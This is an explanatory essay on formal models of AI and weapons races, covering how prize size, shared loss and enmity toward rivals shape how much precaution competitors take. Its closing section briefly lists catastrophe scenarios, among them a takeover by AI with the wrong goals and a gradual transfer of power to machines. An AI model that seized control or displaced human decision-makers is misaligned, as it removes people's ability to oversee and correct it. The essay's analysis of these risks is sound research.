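# How the size of a shared catastrophe, relative to the prize, decides whether technology races are safe or reckless

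## What is being compared: the prize, the loss and the chance of disaster

In a technology race with a shared catastrophe, the effort that helps a competitor win also raises the risk of a disaster that strikes everyone, including the winner. Since 2013, economists, political scientists and philosophers have built formal models of such races, mostly with artificial intelligence (AI) in mind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes a much earlier example. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller realized that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. The Americans continued, partly because they feared a German bomb. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) gives a smaller-scale example, in which criminal gangs fight over a city. Violence helps each gang against the others, but beyond some unknown level of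 violence the government cracks down on all of them.

In each case a contestant can make disaster less likely only by giving up some speed or strength. Precaution means any such choice, including slower development, longer testing or tighter limits on what the technology may do. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes the same trade-off between safety and performance in the race for states with a dangerous new military technology.

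Some modelers conclude that a worse catastrophe always produces more precaution, and others that it makes no difference. Much of the disagreement arises because they compare different quantities.

A shared loss weakens the selfish case for caution. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a model of a race for AI supremacy, developers who skip safety procedures move faster but run a personal risk of disaster, which a developer who always follows the procedures escapes. When the loss is shared, caution protects a contestant only from its own mistakes, and the contestant may still perish through a rival's. A reckless contestant also has no selfish reason to count the harm it does to others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies this to the leading AI companies, where each gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the hazard that its speed adds.

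### Four outcomes

For any one contestant, a race can end in four ways that matter:

- Nobody races, and things stay as they are.
- The contestant wins, and no disaster follows.
- A rival wins, and no disaster follows.
- Catastrophe strikes, whoever caused it.

The natural baseline is a world in which nobody races. Measured against it, the prize, W, is what the winner gains, and the shared loss, D, is the damage that a catastrophe does to each contestant.

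A rival's safe victory is harder to value, because it may leave a contestant better or worse off than at the start. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give the losing country a positive payoff, since it can adopt the technology once the other country has developed it. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, expects the loser's share of the benefits to be about zero. A country that fears domination by the winner would put its payoff well below zero. A contestant's enmity toward a rival is the gap between its payoff from winning and its payoff if the rival wins safely. The sizes of W and D do not determine this gap.

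### The lone actor's rule

Start with an actor that has no rivals. It can build the technology or leave it alone. If it builds, catastrophe follows with probability q, and otherwise it collects the prize. Building is worthwhile if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

(1 − q)W > qD

Moving the terms in q to one side gives W > q(W + D), and so the actor builds if

q < W/(W + D).

The right-hand side is the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which the actor is indifferent between building and not building. If the loss D equals the prize W, the break-even risk is 50 percent. It falls to 10 percent if D is nine times W, and to 1 percent if D is ninety-nine times W. Only the ratio of D to W matters, so doubling both does not change the decision.

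The rule also shows how large the prize must be, relative to the loss, to justify a given risk. Gan's calibration uses two scenarios for the chance of catastrophe when AI development runs at full speed, 75 percent and 25 percent. If the only alternative were to gain and lose nothing, an actor would need a prize at least three times as large as the loss to accept the 75 percent risk, and at least one third as large to accept the 25 percent risk.

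*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) works out a lone actor's problem with economic magnitudes in place of W and D. A single decision-maker for all of humanity chooses how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a yearly risk of human extinction. Jones takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about six times a year's consumption. At a 1 percent risk, the expected loss in the first year is equivalent to 6 percent of consumption, less than the 10 percent gain, so the decision-maker runs the AI. At 2 percent, the expected loss rises to 12 percent, and the decision-maker shuts the AI down at once. The break-even risk for the first year is about 1.7 percent. Jones admits that the 1 and 2 percent figures are made up, but they show that a small difference in risk can reverse the decision.

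The probability q can be read as an actor's own degree of belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, expected utility theorists often interpret probabilities this way, although the mathematics does not require it. On this reading, the rule predicts what an actor will do given what it believes. Two actors with identical stakes may make different choices because one thinks the technology is safe, and the actor that builds it may be mistaken.

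### When somebody will race anyway

The lone actor compares building with a world in which nobody builds. Take that world away and the sum changes. Suppose that a careful rival will build the technology, safely and for certain, unless the contestant gets there first. Holding back now delivers the rival's victory, and the contestant should build if

(1 − q) × (value of winning − value of losing safely) > q × (value of losing safely − value of catastrophe).

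What decides the matter is the stakes ratio:

(value of winning − value of losing safely) / (value of losing safely − value of catastrophe)

If R is this ratio, the contestant accepts any risk below R/(1 + R). The lone actor's rule has the same form, with W/D in place of R. The two ratios are equal only when losing safely leaves a contestant where it started.

Suppose the prize is 10 and the shared loss is 90, so that W/D is 0.11 and the break-even risk is 10 percent. If a rival's safe victory leaves the contestant 10 worse off, winning is 20 better than losing, and losing is 80 better than catastrophe. The stakes ratio is then 0.25 and the acceptable risk is 20 percent. If the rival's victory leaves the contestant 40 worse off, the stakes ratio is 1 and the acceptable risk is 50 percent. If the rival would instead share enough to leave the contestant 5 better off than before, the acceptable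 risk drops to 5 percent. The prize and the catastrophe are the same in all three cases. "Break-even risk" and "stakes ratio" are not standard terms, but are used here to compare models that use different symbols.

Polborn reports two statements by Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American bomb project, that imply different stakes ratios. When he first heard that a bomb might detonate the oceans, Compton thought it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run any chance of ending mankind, which implies a stakes ratio of zero. Later he was willing to go ahead if the chance was below about three in a million. If he still saw a German victory as the alternative, his ratio had risen to about 0.000003, meaning that he considered the loss from a Nazi victory to extinction about 330,000 times as large as the loss from an American victory to a Nazi one. Polborn calls the idea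 that anyone could bound the probability so precisely "pure fantasy". That criticism is fair, but it concerns Compton's estimate of q, not his stakes ratio.

A careful rival is the easy case. Let the rival's own attempt carry a probability r of catastrophe. Holding back is now worth less than before, and the contestant should build if

(1 − q)(1 + R) > 1 − r.

With a stakes ratio of 0.25 and a rival who runs a 10 percent risk, the contestant will accept a risk of up to 28 percent. If the rival's attempt is exactly as dangerous as the contestant's own, so that r equals q, abstaining would not lower the chance of disaster. The loss then gives the contestant no reason to abstain, and the condition holds for any positive R and any risk short of certainty.

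Tan gives each comparison its own threshold. A contestant meets the survival threshold if building is better for it than not building at all, which is the comparison a lone actor would make. To meet the preemption threshold, it only has to be better off leading than following, so it can meet this one without meeting the first. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar gap in a different way. Above a critical market size, firms in their model race toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can stand in for people at most work, even though reaching it has negative expected value for them and no lone actor would pursue it on those terms.

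### Why the zero point is free

The papers use different zero points for their payoffs. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, give disaster a value of 0. Stafford and colleagues give it −1 and set winning at 0. Polborn also gives disaster −1 but sets losing safely at 0, while Tan sets not deploying the technology at 0. Readers new to these papers may wonder why disaster is worth 0, or only one less than losing safely.

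Utility numbers represent an agent's choices among gambles, and nothing else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, a utility function represents them and is unique "up to positive affine transformation". This means that multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each leaves the agent's ranking of gambles unchanged. In an example from LessWrong's entry *utility function*, the step from vanilla ice cream to chocolate is 60 percent as large as the step from no ice cream to vanilla. Adding 5 to every utility leaves both steps unchanged, and doubling every utility doubles both, so the ratio between them stays the same.

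So only ratios of differences carry information, and the stakes ratio is one of these. Here are the preferences from the example above (prize 10, shared loss 90, a rival's victory costing 10) on four scales:

| Outcome | Measured from nobody racing | Armstrong and colleagues | Stafford and colleagues | Polborn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contestant wins safely | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Nobody races | 0 | no such outcome | −0.1 | no such outcome |
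| Rival wins safely | −10 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Catastrophe | −90 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Stakes ratio | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

All four describe the same contestant, so setting the value of catastrophe at 0 or −1 assumes nothing about its size, which is determined by the other entries. Polborn's single parameter, the value of winning, is the stakes ratio. When it equals 1, he points out, a player would be indifferent between surviving without the prize and a fair lottery between the prize and the catastrophe. He thinks almost everyone would refuse this form of Russian roulette.

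The other two papers use a parameter e, for enmity, which is how far a rival's victory falls below one's own on a scale where winning is worth 1 more than catastrophe. The stakes ratio is then e/(1 − e), and e is the highest chance of catastrophe a contestant would accept to turn a certain, safe defeat into a victory. Stafford and colleagues illustrate their results with e at 0.3 and 0.6. At 0.6, a state would accept up to a 60 percent chance of mutual disaster rather than see its rival win safely.

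The zeros in the model by Armstrong and colleagues imply that the disaster reaches every firm. They don't allow one firm's loss to be compared with another's, because each firm has its own scale. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) nevertheless infers from them that the disaster affects all the firms equally. The model does assume that e is the same for every firm.

A modeller is free to set the value of catastrophe at zero but must still make substantive assumptions about what is lost. Jones calls the utility of death "a free normalization", but then has to specify how much better it is to be alive, which is where the factor of six enters. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms whose profits stop forever when disaster strikes. Zero is the right number for firms that earn nothing, but they also assume that firms care only about lost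 profits, which is a factual assumption about firms. They acknowledge that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms took some account of the wider damage.

### Replies to a rival who is also choosing

So far the rival's choice has been fixed. But real rivals make the same calculation, and each one's answer depends on the other's. In game theory, a best reply is the choice that serves a player best given what the other does. A dominant strategy is a best reply to everything the other might do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which each is a best reply to the others, so no player gains by changing only their own choice.

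Return to the contestant with a prize of 10, a shared loss of 90 and a cost of 10 if the rival wins, and give the rival the same stakes. Each may hold back or race. A player who races alone wins; if both race, each has an even chance; and either way the race carries the same risk of catastrophe. The expected payoffs are these:

| Contestant | Rival | Contestant's payoff at 5% risk | Contestant's payoff at 20% risk |
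|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Holds back | 5 | −10 |
| Holds back | Races | −14 | −26 |
| Races | Races | −4.5 | −18 |

At 5 percent, each player does better by racing, whether the rival holds back (5 beats 0) or races (−4.5 beats −14). Racing is therefore a dominant strategy, and mutual racing is the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual restraint. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950.

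At 20 percent, a player still does best to race if the other races, but now does better to hold back if the other holds back. This makes the game a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. The game has two equilibria, a safe one in which both players hold back and a reckless one in which both race. Both prefer the safe one, and each will hold back if sufficiently confident that the other will too.

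Companies that say they want mutual restraint could be in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, since players in both games prefer it to mutual racing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who in January 2026 both favored a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In a prisoner's dilemma, that difficulty would nearly rule out a pause, because each side would want to break the agreement. It matters less in a stag hunt, where players mainly need assurance that the others will pause.

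Precaution is usually a matter of degree. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, for example, teams choose a safety level anywhere between 0 and 1. In the ordinary kind of equilibrium, each contestant chooses the level at which taking slightly less precaution would gain it as much from a better chance of winning as it would lose from the added risk. The gain depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how strongly a small lead raises the chance of victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

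Sometimes no such point exists. If cutting precaution benefits contestants at every level, they cut it as far as they can, and if it never benefits them, they take every available precaution. An equilibrium at either limit is called a corner solution. When contestants strongly prefer the least precaution possible, a slightly larger loss from disaster will not make them more careful. The loss has to grow until some precaution is worthwhile, and in some models no loss is large enough.

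## Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2013 race: when teams drop all precaution

Armstrong and colleagues released their model in 2013 as a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and *AI & Society* published it in 2016. The model takes only a few pages of algebra, and several later models build on it. Teams in the model drop all precaution only when they are equally able. Otherwise they take some precaution, and the amount depends on how far apart their abilities are and how much they would mind losing.

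In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level, so the losers' safety levels don't affect the danger.

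A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 in a disaster. Here e is the level of enmity between teams, which is the same for all teams and lies between 0 and 1.

Complete precaution lowers a team's score by one point, so µ measures how much ability matters relative to risk-taking. If µ is 10, two teams will usually differ in ability by more than a point, and skipping precautions rarely changes the winner. If µ is 0.1, even the weakest team can overtake an equally careful leader by reducing its safety by little more than a tenth of a point.

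A team with no rivals would choose complete precaution, since safety would only slow it down. All the danger in this model therefore comes from competition, whereas the lone actor considered earlier faced a risk q that no amount of care could lower.

### How much precaution teams take

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three states of knowledge. In the first, no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. They thought this was close to the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

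All the teams are then in the same position, so the task is to find a safety level s that each would choose if the others did. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Two things change:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. A win gives it s, and losing to an equally careful rival gives it (1 − e)s, so each extra win is worth es. The expected gain is εes/µ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and those wins are now more dangerous by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

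In equilibrium the two are equal, which gives

s = µ/(en),

or complete precaution if µ/(en) is 1 or more.

The gain from cutting corners depends on s. As precaution falls, the world the winner takes over is less likely to survive, so winning is worth less. *Superintelligence 28*, a set of notes for a 2015 reading group on Bostrom's book, uses this point to question his remark that a race may lead to minimum precautions. A team that spends nothing on safety is trying to win a worthless world, and would often prefer a smaller chance of winning a better one.

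In the second case, each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. The same balancing gives a safety level of x/(en − e + 1). Weak teams take less precaution than strong ones because a team's own lower safety hurts it only when it wins, and weak teams seldom win.

In the third case everyone's capability is public, and what matters is the lead, ∆, of the ablest team over the second. Let the leader's safety level be s. The follower can overtake by choosing a level just below s − ∆, which is then also its expected payoff. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)s. So it accepts defeat as long as

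(1 − e)s ≥ s − ∆, or s ≤ ∆/e.

The leader therefore chooses ∆/e, the highest safety level at which the follower will not try to overtake it. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the follower's safety level as (1 − e)∆/e, exactly ∆ below the leader's. The two teams' scores are then equal, and the follower will overtake if the leader takes any more care. Currie (2026), who borrows the rules of this race in *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, makes explicit that the leader wins ties.

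Of the two teams' enmities, only the follower's affects this calculation. If they differed, a leader that feared disaster far more than its rival did would still have to take just as much risk.

| What teams know | Safety level when partial | No precaution | Complete precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | µ = 0 | µ ≥ en |
| Own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | x = 0 | x ≥ en − e + 1 |
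| Everyone's capability | ∆/e (the winner's) | ∆ = 0 | ∆ ≥ e |

With any enmity at all, then, complete precaution holds over a range of conditions, but zero precaution only at a single point.

### The dead heat

The contestant in the earlier examples had a prize of 10, a shared loss of 90 and a loss of 10 if its rival won. Its enmity on the present scale is 0.2. When two such teams race and both know who is ahead, the leader takes complete precaution if its lead is 0.2 or more. With a lead of 0.1, its safety level is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With a lead of 0.01, the risk is 95 percent. With no lead, neither team takes any precaution and disaster is certain.

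Two equal teams end up at zero safety because, at any higher level they share, either could win outright by going slightly lower. At zero, a team that raised its safety alone would only lose to a rival whose AI was sure to fail. So although winning at zero is worthless and both teams would prefer a world worth winning, neither can restore one alone.

Competition leaves even the losing team worse off. When the lead is 0.1, the leader's expected payoff is 0.5 and the follower's is 0.4. If the follower dropped out, the leader would take complete precaution, raising its own payoff to 1 and doubling the follower's to 0.8. But a promise alone to concede is not credible, because against a completely careful leader the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.9, for an expected payoff just under 0.9 instead of 0.8.

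An exact tie is unlikely, but a near tie is almost as bad, and some policies make near ties more likely. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, argues that publishing algorithms and source code would narrow the gaps between developers, so that they differed mainly in computing power and data. Suppose a control method needs six months of work after the rest of an AI is finished, or makes the AI run a hundred times slower. A developer with a large lead could accept the delay or the slower speed, but one in a close race might lose to someone less careful.

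The dead-heat result also requires that the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this by adding luck, with a parameter m for how decisive the score is. A team that leads by 0.1 wins about 73 percent of the time when m is 10 and about 88 percent when m is 20. The 2013 model is the limit in which m is infinite. Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula for the chance of winning implies that two equal teams choose a safety level of 2/(em), where e is enmity, or complete precaution if that is 1 or more. This level stays above zero for any finite m. At an enmity of 0.2, equal teams take complete precaution when m is 10, and their safety level falls to 0.5 when m is 20 and to 0.1 when m is 100.

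Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman see rising decisiveness in the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing key results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the Americans to forecast when they would have a bomb, and they went on to put speed ahead of safety. This history fits the model, but the United States' entry into the war in December 1941 could also explain the hurry, without any change in decisiveness.

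### What a worse disaster changes

The payoff for disaster is fixed at 0, so a worse disaster has to enter the model through e. Measured from a world in which nobody races,

e = (value of winning − value of losing safely)/(W + D).

A larger shared loss lowers e, and a lower e always means less risk. The next table shows how much the risk falls for two teams and a µ of 0.5. The shared losses are based, as before, on a prize of 10 and a loss of 10 if the rival wins. The last three columns give the risk of disaster, averaged over the teams' possible capabilities.

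| Enmity e | Stakes ratio e/(1 − e) | Shared loss D | Nobody's capability known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 190 | 0% | 70% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 30 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 12.2 | 72% | 82% | 81% |
| 1 | no limit | 10 | 75% | 83% | 83% |

When everyone's capability is known, teams take complete precaution only if e is no larger than the lead. With these payoffs and a lead of 0.1, the shared loss must be at least 190, or 19 times the prize. With a lead of 0.01, it must be at least 1,990, or 199 times the prize. If the teams are tied, no finite loss is enough. When nobody's capability is known, two teams with a µ of 0.5 need a loss of only 70 to take complete precaution.

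Safety responds much less to the size of the loss when teams know only their own capability. As the loss grows, e falls toward zero and the safety level, x/(en − e + 1), rises toward the team's capability, x, so a team with capability below 1 never reaches complete precaution. With two teams and a µ of 0.5, no shared loss can bring the risk below 67 percent.

This is surprising, since teams with almost no enmity hardly care who wins. But suppose every team took complete precaution. A very weak team with even a trace of enmity would gain by cutting its safety a little, because its chances would improve slightly and it wins so rarely that it would give up next to nothing. Slightly stronger teams would then have to worry about losing to a reckless one, which is bad even for a team with no enmity, so they would cut their own safety to stay ahead. The teams above them would do the same, and so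 on up the scale.

At the other extreme, as e approaches 1, a rival's safe victory becomes as bad as disaster. The stakes ratio grows without limit, and a team facing certain defeat would accept almost any risk to escape it. In a public race, however, the leader's safety level falls only to ∆. Safety falls only to µ/n when nobody's capability is known, and to x/n when teams know only their own. These teams keep some precaution because they still want to avoid disaster if they win. The follower in a public race drops all precaution, since defeat and disaster are equally bad for it. Armstrong and colleagues set aside enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer disaster to its rival's success. In Stafford and colleagues' model of rival states, the degree of enmity also affects whether the state that is behind deploys a risky technology at all.

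Contestants can also lower their enmity, e, without changing the disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* describes firms that promise to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes, which narrows the gap between winning and losing. In the race with a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.2, the risk was 50 percent. If both firms pledge half the prize, and each regards a donation as half as bad as a rival's victory, the leader's safety level rises from 0.5 to 0.95. Its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to about 0.9, even though it gives away half of what it wins.

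Knowledge of capabilities tends to raise the risk, as the table shows, and Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard. Whether it is worse for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the other parameters. Private knowledge is more dangerous at low µ and low enmity, but public knowledge is more dangerous at high µ. With two teams, a µ of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3 percent if capabilities are private and 10 percent if they are public. This is because a reckless team can win in the private case only if it is weak and all its rivals are weaker still, whereas in the public case the top two teams only need to be close in capability for the winner to be reckless.

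More competitors usually raise the risk of disaster. If nobody's capability is known, and both µ and e are 0.5, the risk is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Mergers between projects therefore usually make the race safer in this model. But when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, extra teams reduce the risk because the winner is less likely to be weak.

### What the model leaves out

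In the model, every team must race. In the example with a lead of 0.1, the leader has an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 90, so its expected payoff is −40, and the follower's is −50. Both would be far better off if nobody raced, which would give each a payoff of 0. Complete precaution differs from abstaining because the winner still builds the AI. The model also assumes, generously, that complete precaution removes all danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the assumption that everyone races but acknowledge it as a limitation, noting that most states have never invested in a nuclear weapons program.

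The model also sets no absolute size for the shared loss. If the rival's victory cost 40 instead of 10, and the shared loss were 240 instead of 90, e would still be 0.2 and both teams would behave as before. A fall in e may mean that the disaster has become worse or that the rival has become more tolerable, and both changes have the same effect in the model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loss from a disaster vary between states, on the guess that democracies mind such losses more than autocracies do. They find that a higher average loss never makes the race less safe. But a democracy takes less precaution against an autocracy than against another democracy, even though it would lose just as much in a disaster, because it responds to the autocracy's corner-cutting.

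The model's trade-off between safety and speed, in which each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit, is an assumption. Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, thought the model probably too simple to fit reality well. Precaution may improve a team's position if customers reward careful firms, or if useful AI has to work closely with people over long periods. Where it does, the pressure to cut corners is weaker than the formulas imply.

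In the 2013 model, the losers' technology is also harmless, so a follower that drops all precaution endangers nobody if it loses. Real competitors run tests and release products along the way, and any of these might go wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let the loser's safety level count toward the overall risk. A team's care then partly benefits its rival whenever the rival wins, so each team takes less care. If both teams' safety counts equally and neither knows its own capability, then where precaution is partial, teams with an enmity of 0.2 choose 90 percent of the safety level they would have chosen if only the winner's mattered. Teams with an enmity of 0.9 choose 55 percent. Where every contestant's choice adds to the danger, as with the gangs whose violence brings a crackdown on them all, contestants may abandon precaution entirely even for a small prize.

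## How bad a rival's victory is: the model of Stafford, Trager and Dafoe

In the model that Stafford and colleagues circulated in 2022, states, unlike the teams in the 2013 race, can hold back a dangerous technology until they understand it better, though a rival may then deploy first. Whether a state that has fallen behind will wait depends largely on how bad it expects defeat to be.

In one of their historical examples of the trade-off, President Eisenhower secretly gave American commanders in Europe authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. This improved the odds of stopping an invasion, but Eisenhower knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start an unintended nuclear war.

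### How the race works

Two states compete for a strategic advantage, which goes to the first to deploy the technology successfully. Each state's technical knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3. In every round, both states see both levels and then decide whether to deploy. A state at level 2 can deploy either a version of capability 2, the most powerful it can build, or a weaker version of capability 1, which it understands better. A state at level 1 can build only capability 1. After each round, each state has a chance α of moving up a level. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it safely, with certain success.

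Below level 3, an attempt can succeed, cause a disaster or come to nothing:

- At the limit of a state's knowledge, an attempt causes a disaster with probability δ₀. One level below that limit, the probability is only δ₁.
- An attempt with capability 1 ends the race, in victory or disaster, with probability p₁. With capability 2 the probability is p₂, which is higher.

If both states deploy, the one with the more capable version tries first, and the other tries only if the first attempt comes to nothing. Chance decides who goes first if the versions are equally capable.

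The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is again enmity and is below 1. Both get −1 in a disaster. A race that never ends has a payoff between those of winning and losing.

Suppose the leader has knowledge 2 and the laggard has knowledge 1. Both can deploy capability 1, which is the leader's cautious option and the laggard's only option. For the same performance, the leader takes a risk of δ₁ and the laggard takes a higher risk, δ₀.

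### When the laggard gambles

Consider first two states tied at level 2. If both wait until one has mastered the technology, each has an even chance of losing, for an expected payoff of −e/2. A cautious attempt in the meantime ends the race with probability p₁ and so avoids that prospect, which is worth p₁e/2, but it adds a risk of disaster of δ₁. Deploying early therefore pays if

ep₁ > 2δ₁.

Now take a laggard that is sure to lose if it waits. An attempt wins with probability p₁ − δ₀, which is an improvement of e over defeat. It causes a disaster with probability δ₀, which is worse than defeat by 1 − e. The laggard should gamble if

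e(p₁ − δ₀) > (1 − e)δ₀, or ep₁ > δ₀.

As e approaches 1, the right-hand side of the first inequality goes to zero. Defeat is then almost as bad for the laggard as disaster, so it has very little to lose by risking disaster.

A real laggard may still catch up, so its exact threshold, τ, differs a little from δ₀. Stafford and colleagues show that τ lies between 2δ₁ and p₂ − δ₀ + δ₁. They prove that behavior falls into three regions if δ₁ is low, δ₀ is intermediate and knowledge grows either slowly or quickly enough:

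- If ep₁ is at most 2δ₁, nobody deploys until somebody has mastered the technology, and there is no risk.
- If ep₁ is between 2δ₁ and τ, the laggard waits. The leader waits or deploys its cautious version, and if the laggard catches up, both deploy cautious versions.
- If ep₁ is above τ, the laggard gambles. The leader deploys either its cautious version or its most powerful one.

For one of their charts, Stafford and colleagues set δ₀ at 0.11, δ₁ at 0.01, p₂ at 0.25 and α at 0.01. If p₁ is 0.14, an attempt by the laggard has a 3 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of disaster. A cautious attempt by the leader has a 13 percent chance of winning and a 1 percent chance of disaster. With these numbers, τ is about 0.111, so the laggard gambles once e exceeds 0.79. The shared losses in the table again assume a prize of 10 and a loss of 10 if the rival wins. The last two columns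 give the chance that the race ends in disaster.

| Enmity e | Shared loss D | Laggard | Leader | Risk with one state behind | Risk if tied at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.14 | 130 or more | Waits | Waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.14 to 0.16 | 113 to 130 | Waits | Waits | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 0.16 to 0.79 | 15 to 113 | Waits | Deploys cautious version | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| Above 0.79 | 10 to 15 | Gambles | Deploys cautious version | 41% | 6.8% |

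A worse disaster makes this race safer only in steps. Raising the shared loss from 20 to 110 changes neither state's behavior. But a loss of about one and a half times the prize stops the laggard from gambling, and a loss of 13 times the prize lets both states wait until the technology is safe. A worse defeat makes the race less safe. If the shared loss stays at 90 but a state loses 70 instead of 10 when its rival wins, e rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the laggard gambles.

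The leader in this example deploys its cautious version whether or not the laggard gambles, but it has a stronger reason to deploy if the laggard gambles. If the leader waited, the laggard would keep trying, and the risk of disaster would be about 70 percent instead of 41. Stafford and colleagues compare this motive to the case for preventive war. The motive disappears if a disaster harms only the state that causes it, but they find that a desperate laggard still gambles in that case.

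The same motive can lead tied states to deploy when they could both have waited. Where there are several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues report the safest, so waiting is not always the only equilibrium when they report it. In the example, with a shared loss of 130, tied states can wait if each trusts the other to do so. If each expects the other to deploy, both deploy, because winning quickly is the only way to stop the other's repeated attempts. This second equilibrium persists until the loss reaches about 2,090, or 209 times the prize.

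At high enmity, the tie is much safer than the gap, whereas a dead heat was the worst case in the 2013 model. The results differ because a tied competitor in the 2013 model could win outright by taking a little extra risk. Here, a tied state that switched to its most powerful version would try first, but its attempt's chance of winning would rise only from 13 to 14 percent, while the chance of disaster would rise from 1 to 11 percent.

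A laggard also needs a high enough chance of winning to make gambling worthwhile. At an enmity of 0.9, a laggard that was otherwise certain to lose would give up if gambling gave it less than about a 1.2 percent chance of winning. The most dangerous laggard is therefore one that is clearly behind but still has a chance. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some laboratory support for this, as participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

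### Why safer technology can make the race riskier

Making the most powerful version safer can backfire, because states that would have held it back may now deploy it. Stafford and colleagues show this with an enmity of 0.3 and a technology that usually works on the first attempt. If the most powerful version carries a 22 percent risk of disaster, the leader and the laggard both wait, and the overall risk is about 4 percent. If researchers cut that version's risk to 16 percent, both states deploy it at once, and the overall risk rises to about 17 percent. Because both states are then already deploying it, further safety improvements lower the overall risk.

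When enmity is higher, states deploy the powerful version even when it is quite dangerous, so safety research starts to help sooner. Lowering enmity never raises the risk in the safest equilibrium. Stafford and colleagues therefore think building trust between rivals may work better than trying to widen or narrow the gap between them.

### Aschenbrenner's case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) describes a race for advanced AI in which enmity would be high. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, argues that the free world's survival is at stake. He expects AI far more capable than any human to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He points to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people.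 He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power, because better sensors and swarms of tiny drones could find and disable its nuclear weapons.

Aschenbrenner also thinks defeat could be permanent. Past dictators had to fear coups and uprisings, but one with obedient robot soldiers and police would not. He admits he does not know what China's leaders intend, and that they might behave responsibly, but he still considers their victory too dangerous to risk.

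He still cares about avoiding catastrophe, and wants the United States to have a lead of about two years so that it can stop for six months if safety requires it. He expects it to race "no holds barred" if its lead is only two months. He considers a treaty unrealistic because any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign one would also see how much it could gain by breaking it.

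### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that victory would be so decisive or racing so safe. Even if a country with today's AI would be helpless against a very advanced system, a country one step behind might not be. Decisive superiority may require a lead of many steps, which a rival could prevent by stealing a model or by sabotaging or bombing a data center. Theft is possible because AI companies reach only about level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale. Aschenbrenner also worries about theft, but he concludes that it lets China compete and that America must secure its laboratories. His view and theirs are both reasonable, since easy theft makes losing the lead more likely but also makes it matter less.

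Their argument about risk begins with five possible catastrophes: a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, misuse by whoever controls it, preventive war, a series of smaller shocks that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Technical work on making AI follow its designers' intentions directly addresses only the first. The others also need laws, institutions and agreements, which take time.

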